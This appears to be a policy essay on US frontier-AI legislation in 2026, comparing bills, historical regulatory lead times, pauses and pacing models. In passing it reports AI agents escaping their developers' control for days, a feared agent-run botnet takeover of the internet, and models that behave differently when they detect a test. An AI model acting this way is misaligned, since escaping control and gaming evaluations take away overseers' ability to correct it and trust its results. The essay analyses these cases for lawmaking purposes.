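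It is hard to decide which systems the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers, because it gives two definitions that are difficult to apply. The first covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is close to the danger people worry about, but nobody can safely test for it by letting a system try. The second covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the Act's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court might have to decide at once whether the ban applied to a product already on sale.

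Congress had little time to consider any of this. When members returned on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before the campaign for the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would give companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws, but the senators published no text. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election concerned electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

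The White House preferred voluntary agreements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to new models, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The White House later told frontier developers to hire their external auditors by 31 December.

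If the companies comply, they will have auditors about three months after signing, sooner than any of the bills could require. But the accord is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company that hires a lenient auditor or ignores its auditor's criticism.

### Stronger bills after the election

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate on a bill.

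On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. An understaffed agency might therefore let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The review would also focus much more on what people might do with a model than on whether the model might escape control.

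Three representatives addressed that second problem directly in the SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The next day Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare these two with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and consider SAFE the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release or order an emergency halt. A developer would be liable to third parties if its model harmed them through actions no one intended.

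The SAFE draft would also let the government's AI testing centre require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or the inputs to development. The centre could require "meaningful human oversight" as well, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computation would be fairly easy to check, but limits on capabilities would be much harder, because no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units and developers would dispute how much a model had improved.

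Hashim and colleagues object mainly that most of the SAFE draft would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the power to order an emergency halt would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the other duties would begin around July 2028. On the faster of the trends discussed earlier, AI systems would reach an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a working year at about the same time.

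A lack of money could cause further delay. Kornbluh puts the testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The centre could not keep experienced evaluators inside every large AI company for long on that budget.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What officials could do to a model |
|---|---|---|
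| FRONTIER Act | introduced in July; Trahan is revising it | suspend development, release or internal use for a limited time |
| AI Kill Switch Act | introduced in July; in committee | order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | announced in September | prohibit it altogether |
| American AI Security Act | introduced in November; in committee | delay its release for up to 60 days and require changes |
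| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | block its release, halt it in an emergency, limit how fast its successors improve |
| MONITOR Act | introduced in December | refuse it a licence for release |

A power to block release would not stop a system that is already running inside a company, as OpenAI's agents were. To stop one, officials would need the emergency powers in FRONTIER or SAFE, a ban, or a Kill Switch Act without its exception for tests. They would also need to learn of the problem in time, and the company would have to be able to carry out an order to stop it.

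The best-attended hearings of early December were about chip exports rather than model safety. Members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about advanced chips that may have reached China, and the Senate Banking Committee planned to question the Commerce Secretary on 17 December. Restrictions on chip exports were more likely to pass before the new year than any of the model safety bills, because legislators could attach them to the annual defence bill.

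Democrats were also arguing about which committee should handle AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a new one because AI falls under so many existing committees. Cruz said it made no sense to take AI away from his committee, and some incoming House chairs had similar objections. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, promised an ambitious AI agenda in January but had not said which arrangement he preferred.

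### Haste, China and the time left

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that lawmakers should treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, without smothering innovation.

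The steamboat law of 1838 gives some support to Johnson's worry about haste. Congress passed it within three months of a disaster, and one of its safety rules may have caused explosions. But Congress already had six years of earlier bills and a set of experiments to learn from, so more time would not necessarily have produced a better law.

The worry about China applies to some bills much more than others. A pause or a ban would hold back American companies directly, so Vinge's objection that someone else will get there first is a strong one. Requiring companies to report incidents or keep a working off switch would cost the largest ones very little and hardly slow them. Restricting chip exports, which many members of both parties support, would slow Chinese developers instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position in a legislative outline of 30 November. Common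 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts and that a ban was still necessary.

Those who want to act quickly include some Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI, which put her at odds with Johnson. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their AI is widely used. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies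 regulate themselves. The comparison supports his point about self-regulation but is less useful on timing, since Congress can still regulate social media.

In a July statement cited by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Whitesides's bill would have the testing centre track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems. The bill would not restrain anyone, but Congress would learn sooner about an acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic.

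A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, that a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write good laws. He proposes to lengthen the window, *W*, instead of shortening the lead time, *L*. But a compulsory halt would itself need a law, and Trump would probably veto it.

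Public opinion favours the people who want to slow AI down. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", though the poll came in a month of unusually alarming news, and people can hold that view without wanting any particular bill. The election results are also hard to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking more about electricity bills and land than about losing control of machines.

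### Overriding the states

The sharpest dispute over the bills' wording was about the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state rules on frontier models for three years. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, dropped the time limit. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

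Supporters want one set of national rules because a company cannot easily train a different model for each state. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports their view that consistent national standards would support innovation better than a patchwork of state laws. State laws on AI in general do vary, but in December 2026 only three dealt with frontier safety, and California's and New York's were much alike.

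Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate on 16 September not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, praised the act for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Lieu accepted that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules but would reject one that stopped states from going further.

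Timing was also a problem, because the FRONTIER Act would not have required developers to publish frameworks or undergo audits until a year after its enactment. If the override had taken effect first, Congress could have removed duties that officials could already enforce up to a year before anything replaced them.

By December the opponents of an override had mostly won the argument among the sponsors. Trahan rewrote her bill to displace only weaker state laws, and neither SAFE nor MONITOR would override stronger ones. The bills may lose some Republican support as a result. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version of the bill he introduced in July. In 1977 a similar dispute over stricter local rules divided supporters of the recombinant DNA bills, and Congress passed none of them.

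### What is law, and the dates so far

In early December 2026, SB 53 was in force in California, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's audits were at least a year away. Federal officials could use export controls and general laws, such as those against hacking, but no federal statute required a developer to keep its models under control. The accord and the government's early-access scheme were voluntary, and all the federal bills and drafts were still proposals.

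| Date | California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the technology | 2020, products built on GPT-3 | the same |
| First recognised harm or warning | February 2019, when OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model | the same |
| First formal proposal | February 2024, SB 1047 | November 2023, Thune and Klobuchar's bill |
| First binding rule | January 2026, SB 53 | not yet |
| Effective enforcement | open; the state has been able to seek fines since January 2026 | not yet |

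If the power to fine counts as enforcement, California's lead time, *L*, was 23 months, compared with 63 for the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. California was quicker partly because it accepted weaker enforcement powers. The European Commission can order changes to a model or have it taken off the market, while California can only fine the company.

By December 2026, 37 months after the 2023 bill, there was still no binding federal rule. Counting from that bill is a little unfair, because Thune and Klobuchar wrote it before anyone had seen agents like those of July 2026. But the later bills had not got far either, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027, when they lapse. Even if the new Congress passed the original FRONTIER Act in its first month, companies would not have to give the government a framework or an audit until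 January 2028.

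## What made law fast or slow, and what could change the balance

The seven cases give ten sets of dates because atomic energy, weapons and American AI law each need two. The last three columns show intervals in years. *L* is again the lead time of law, from the first formal proposal to effective enforcement. For AI, enforcement here means the power to fine.

| Case | First use | Warning | Proposal | Binding rule | Enforcement | Warning to proposal | Proposal to rule | *L* |
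|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1816 | 1832 | 1838 | 1853 | 16 | 6 | 21 |
| Atomic energy, United States | 1945 | 1939 | Oct 1945 | Aug 1946 | Jan 1947 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Atomic energy, international | 1945 | 1944 | Jun 1946 | Mar 1970 | 1972 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | 1973 | Jul 1974 | Jun 1976 | late 1977 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Learning machines, EU | about 2019 | Feb 2017 | Apr 2021 | due Jan 2027 | not yet | 4 | 5.8 | at least 5.8 |
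| Blinding lasers | none confirmed | 1986 | 1994 | Jul 1998 | none | 8 | 4 | – |
| Autonomous weapons | 1980 | Nov 2012 | Aug 2018 | none | none | 6 | over 8 | – |
| General-purpose AI, EU | 2020 | Feb 2019 | Apr 2021 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 | 2 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Frontier AI, California | 2020 | Feb 2019 | Feb 2024 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Frontier AI, US Congress | 2020 | Feb 2019 | Nov 2023 | none | none | 5 | over 3 | – |

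The six completed lead times run from 15 months to nearly 26 years, with a median of about four and a half years. The median wait between the first warning and the first proposal was about five years. Drafting a rule sooner could shorten that wait without reforming any legislature, but people who complain about slow legislatures tend to overlook it.

### Which features went with speed

Six features might make law faster. The next table lists the cases by the time from proposal to binding rule, with the two that still have no rule at the bottom. Several entries are judgement calls. In 1974, for example, only a few laboratories could join DNA from different species, but many more soon learned how.

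| Case | Visible harm | Few producers | Scarce input | Agency in place | Experts agreed | No rival's consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, United States | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Frontier AI, California | no | yes | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Recombinant DNA | no | partly | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Blinding lasers | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| General-purpose AI, EU | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
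| Learning machines, EU | no | no | no | yes | partly | yes |
| Steamboat boilers | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Atomic energy, international | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | no |
| Autonomous weapons | partly | no | no | no | no | no |
| Frontier AI, US Congress | partly | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The two atomic rows are the closest here to a controlled comparison. Both involved the same technology, bombed cities and scarce material, but Congress could act alone, while a treaty needed Stalin's consent. The law took 15 months and the treaty nearly 26 years. The ban on blinding lasers shows that rivals can agree within a few years when neither loses much by it. So the obstacle is needing the consent of a rival who would have to give up something valuable. A rival can also slow a law that doesn't need its consent, as when American politicians cite China as a reason not to regulate.

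Visible harm sped up lawmaking less than one might expect. Two of the three quickest rules came before anyone was known to have been hurt, while steamboats had been killing people for 22 years before Congress passed its first steamboat law. Disasters mostly sped up the final vote on bills already written. Congress passed the Act of 1838 less than three months after the *Moselle* explosion, but the first bill was six years old by then.

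Having an existing agency mattered most after the rule was in force. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) could enforce its guidelines within about 18 months because it already funded the researchers. Congress had no boiler inspectorate in 1838 and took 14 years to create one that worked.

Compliance with a law is easier to check when an industry has few producers and depends on a scarce input, but these conditions do not seem to get the law passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American companies are building frontier AI, all of which need advanced chips, and Congress still has no rule for them. Expert agreement can help or hinder regulation. Biologists who agreed on a danger got guidelines within two years, but when many of them later agreed that the danger was small, their lobbying helped defeat the bills in Congress.

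A seventh feature, how much the rule took from people able to resist it, may explain more than any of these. California passed its AI law quickly after dropping the stronger duties in the bill that Newsom had vetoed. NIH's rules did not cover private companies, and the laser ban let armies keep the weapons in storage. The Atomic Energy Act was far stricter, but the government already owned the plants. If this is the main reason some laws passed quickly, a legislature that copies them will tend to get weak laws.

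### Why seven cases cannot prove a cause

With so few cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. If a feature unrelated to speed is present in three of seven cases, the chance that those three are the fastest is 1 in 35. With six such features to try, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 16%. Anyone who can also choose how to date the cases, or whether chips count as scarce, will find a good fit more often.

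The cases are also not independent, since three concern the same technology and many of the same companies. Others are unfinished, and an average that leaves them out makes law look faster than it is.

Famous cases are also unusual ones. Historians write about boilers and atomic bombs because the disasters were dramatic or the stakes were enormous, and hardly anyone writes about routine standards that were issued on time. The Government Accountability Office's figures are better evidence of ordinary speed because they cover the standards one regulator issued over three decades. Those standards took more than seven years on average, which does not suggest that the seven cases exaggerate how slow law is.

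A larger collection of cases would help only if it included the failures. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines fifty older ways of checking power, from football referees to American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites, and finds that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to start small, but all fifty survived long enough to be noticed, and nobody knows how many other single rules led nowhere.

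### A first failure that cannot be undone

People learned to regulate earlier technologies partly from accidents. A premise of the argument about self-aware machines is that learning this way will not work for AI, because nobody will be able to correct the first serious failure. The seven cases can't confirm that premise, since people survived all of them.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats loss of control as a hazard, which is the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), monthly hazards add up to a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

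*P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>

A 1% chance of catastrophe each month gives a chance of about 11% over a year. If the catastrophe is irreversible, people can learn only from events that fall short of it.

There are good reasons to take the supposition seriously. A machine that can stop people from correcting it could presumably keep doing so. The success of safeguards on earlier machines may also be weak evidence that they will work on later ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, which warned that safeguards may not hold once AI systems can understand and plan around them. The panel also said that stopping the July intrusion at Hugging Face gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

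The main reason for doubt is that failures vary in severity. The agents in July escaped their makers' control for several days before people regained it. There may be many more partial failures before a permanent one, and each would give legislators some evidence. AI systems also depend on electricity, chips and people to maintain them, which makes it harder to see how a loss of control would become permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Even that might not end human control. Police in several countries took over the Emotet botnet in January 2021. But human criminals had it running again by November, and AI agents might rebuild a botnet more easily.

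Learning from small failures also requires people to recognise them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until July. Partial failures are likely to come first, but nobody can count on learning enough from them in time. Even a fairly small chance that the first great failure will be permanent is reason enough to legislate before it happens.

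The supposition doesn't show which law to pass, but it makes the legislator's job harder, because the first serious attempt has to work. Requiring companies to report near misses is therefore a sensible place to begin, since it costs little and improves later rules.

### Limits that members can tighten by a vote

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every country took part, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lists the protocol among its precedents for cooperation between rivals on AI.

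The protocol's members can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Such a change, called an adjustment, normally binds every member six months after official notice, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

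The members used both procedures in London in June 1990. An adjustment to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 took effect in about eight months. An amendment adding more chemicals to the list took effect after about 25 months, and only for countries that had ratified it. In 1992 the members adjusted the CFC date again, to 1996 for developed countries.

An AI treaty could work similarly, with a fixed duty and an adjustable number, such as the size of training run that requires inspection. EU law already has something like this, since the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act. The fallback vote matters even if nobody uses it, because it means a single objector cannot count on blocking a decision the way Russia did in the weapons talks.

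But adjustments only speed up changes to a treaty that countries have already negotiated. Governments accepted the ozone treaty partly because a few companies made most of the CFCs and were developing substitutes. A government that thinks it is in a race for advanced AI would be very unlikely to let other countries vote to lower its limits. It might accept a narrower power, such as letting them vote to tighten inspections but not to change how much computation each country may use. This would be much weaker than the ozone rules, but still faster than ratifying a new treaty each time the technology changed.

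### Deadlines with a default

The American law on rear-view cameras gave a department three years to write a rule, and the department took six. In November 1984 Congress used a stronger kind of deadline for hazardous waste, in provisions that lawyers called hammers. They set a series of dates after which companies could no longer dispose of certain untreated wastes on land. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set treatment standards by then, companies could treat the waste and dispose of it. Without standards, the ban would eventually be complete.

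An automatic ban on land disposal of solvents and dioxins was due to take effect on 8 November 1986. EPA published its rule on 7 November. It finished the last large group of standards in May 1990, again at the deadline.

The hammers in the 1984 law worked because they made delay hurt the companies awaiting regulation. When an agency misses an ordinary deadline, those companies can carry on as before. Under the 1984 law, they would have lost a cheap way to get rid of their waste if the agency was late, so they had a reason to help it finish.

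Kornbluh wants the same device for AI. For example, Congress could ban companies from releasing models above a certain size after a given date unless the government has published safety standards and the model meets them. Some American proposals do the reverse and let developers release a model if the government's review is late. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises this feature in one of them. Companies gain under such proposals if the government's testing centre is short of staff, whereas under a hammer they would probably lobby for the centre to be well funded.

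A hammer provision also carries risks, because an agency rushing to meet the date may write a bad standard, and the default that applies if it misses the date may be too harsh. Congress allowed for the second risk in 1984 by letting EPA postpone a ban for up to two years where there was not enough capacity to treat the waste. An AI law would need a similar exception, perhaps for models that a company wants to release only to repair a security flaw.

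Legislators should write a default definition into the law as well as a default rule. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count as critical.

### Rules that wait for a capability

A legislature can also pass a rule now that will apply only when machines reach a stated ability. Stock exchanges offer a simple model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that exchanges decide in advance how large a fall in prices will stop trading, so nobody has to decide during a panic. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

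Unlike ordinary early legislation, a rule tied to what machines can do doesn't require legislators to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive. They can do the slow work of passing it before the ability exists, and nobody has to comply if the ability never comes. If South Korean officials had tied duties to what robots could do, their mistaken forecast of a robot in every home would have done no harm.

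Senator Mark Kelly's framework is close to this. According to Kornbluh, government experts would define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. Biologists already work under a similar system of biosafety levels.

AI capability is harder to measure than a share index. METR's time horizon became unreliable above 16 hours, so a rule meant to apply at 2,000 hours would depend on a test that nobody has built. Companies would also have a reason to want low scores, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A legislature could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the rule applies unless a valid test shows that the model is below the threshold. This would catch some harmless models, which is acceptable if the consequence is an inspection or a short delay, but it would be a poor way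 to impose a permanent ban.

Someone also has to be ready to act when a model reaches the level. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The steamboat case supports building that capacity, since inspectors who could do the job arrived 14 years after the rule. Holding off on heavy regulation is riskier, because the need may become clear late, as it did when METR's findings about Anthropic's models took nearly four months to reach the public.

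Governments can sometimes set requirements as customers without waiting for a statute. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an American executive order and purchasing rules made lists of software components a standard requirement for suppliers. A government could similarly refuse to buy AI from any company that has not tested its shutdown mechanism. This requirement would not apply to a developer with no government contracts, but most of the largest developers want such contracts.

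### Pauses inside the companies

All these methods shorten *L* or start it earlier. Other methods would lengthen the window, *W*, and two companies tried this on a small scale in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of extra safeguards.

On 30 November Anthropic said it was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)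 reports that the pause was partial, because smaller-scale research continued.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The newsletter accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic mentioned it in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Evaluators working inside the company could check more, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not kept their promise to give them full employee-like access.

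The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that after six more generations Anthropic won't be able to stop AI, so the waits would total 84 days. He wants the company to stop on its own, whatever its competitors do.

The usual objection to a company stopping alone, that it hands the lead to a rival, is strong against a permanent halt but weaker against a short one. In Gan's scenario for two countries, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Rival companies in the same country may be much closer together than that, but a company with a lead of several months would not lose it by stopping for six weeks.

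### An extra year or two

Amodei has complained for some time that politics is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In his September essay on pacing, he turns to the speed of AI. He thinks slowing down for even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making models safe.

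Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have something to study during a pause. He proposes that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

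His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing. The limit on self-improvement would be a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. If there are six generations, as Häggström assumes, those waits would add 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's aim.

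Even two more years would not be enough for a slow legislature. In the earlier comparison, a law on the European timetable became enforceable 44 months late on the fastest trend, so two more years would still leave it 20 months late. A law with California's 23-month lead time would benefit much more.

Some of Amodei's critics think he asks for too much, and others think he asks for too little. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to keep an American monopoly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries.

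Others suspect a business motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. The suspicion may be fair, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. A rule that makes the leading companies wait before using their best models would probably hurt them more than a newcomer, which has no such model to use. Agreements on pace between a few large companies are more worrying, because the companies could also agree to keep competitors out. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any one lab or interest group. Under a statute, voters could at least remove the people who set the limits.

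### Control of chips

*W* also depends on who can get advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Access to chips would reward countries for regulating, as access to peaceful nuclear technology rewarded countries for joining the nuclear treaty.

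Amodei supports tighter American export controls, including three bills that Mowshowitz also backs. Such controls could keep Chinese developers behind while American ones slow down, which partly answers the objection that rivals would keep going. But smugglers can evade the controls, and developers can learn to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did with R1. Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The countries that make the best chips would also decide who may build advanced AI. An international agency would reduce this concentration of power only if those countries obeyed it too.

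Preventing the theft of models and methods may slow a follower more at first than denying it chips. In Gan's scenario, a follower initially gets 81% of its progress from what it learns from the leader and only 19% from its own research. The 81% comes from assumptions about how quickly the follower would catch up, not from a measurement. Chips would matter more later, as the gap closed and the follower had less to copy.

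### What the pacing models predict

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a stated capability level. Several economists have since modelled the idea.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government. Safety knowledge improves at a speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If the leading model gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. When both race, each firm's profits grow at a rate *n*. When both keep to the speed of safety, profits grow at only *g* × *n*. If racing carries a constant yearly risk λ, both do at least as well by holding back together when

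λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × *n*

With invented values of 30% a year for *n* and one half for *g*, the threshold is a 15% risk of disaster each year.

Each firm may still be tempted to race while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms always race, and at high risk the only stable outcome is for both to pace themselves. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Rivals may therefore slow down too, but this result depends on firms facing the risk and judging it correctly. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. A law requiring companies to disclose their internal models could therefore help them slow down, even if it didn't limit how fast they could develop AI.

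Slowing down can also increase the danger if a rule has the wrong form. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Some of the danger comes from each advance to a stronger model, and the rest from the time people spend with a dangerous one. A delay in which researchers learn nothing can therefore increase the danger by adding to that time.

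One of the rules he examines requires developers to do research with an older model, much as Amodei's waiting period would. If safety research achieved nothing, a version of this rule that used up a one-year lead would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points. Amodei's wait is far shorter, and he expects the research to achieve a good deal. In the same scenario, devoting all computing power to safety before resuming development would cut the risk from 75% to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works. The timing of a pause and what researchers do during it matter as much as its length.

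A regulator might want to promise both that risk will stay below a monthly ceiling and that development will not fall more than a year behind. In Gan's scenario, the final model would need safety knowledge that cuts its hazard about 57-fold. Gaining that knowledge would take at least 17 of the 30 available months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were a little more than half as productive as the scenario assumes, nobody could keep both promises. No one has measured that productivity, so a legislature that wrote both promises into law would be guessing. The law would also require assessors to estimate the hazard, whereas inspectors enforcing a pause need only check that nobody is training new models.

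An agreement between two countries to pause AI development becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats in the second year can advance faster than one that cheats in the first. This leaves the other country less time to respond, so the two must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China calls for a five-year pause.

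These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives governments a reason to work out how to check data centres before they need to. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing these checks now.
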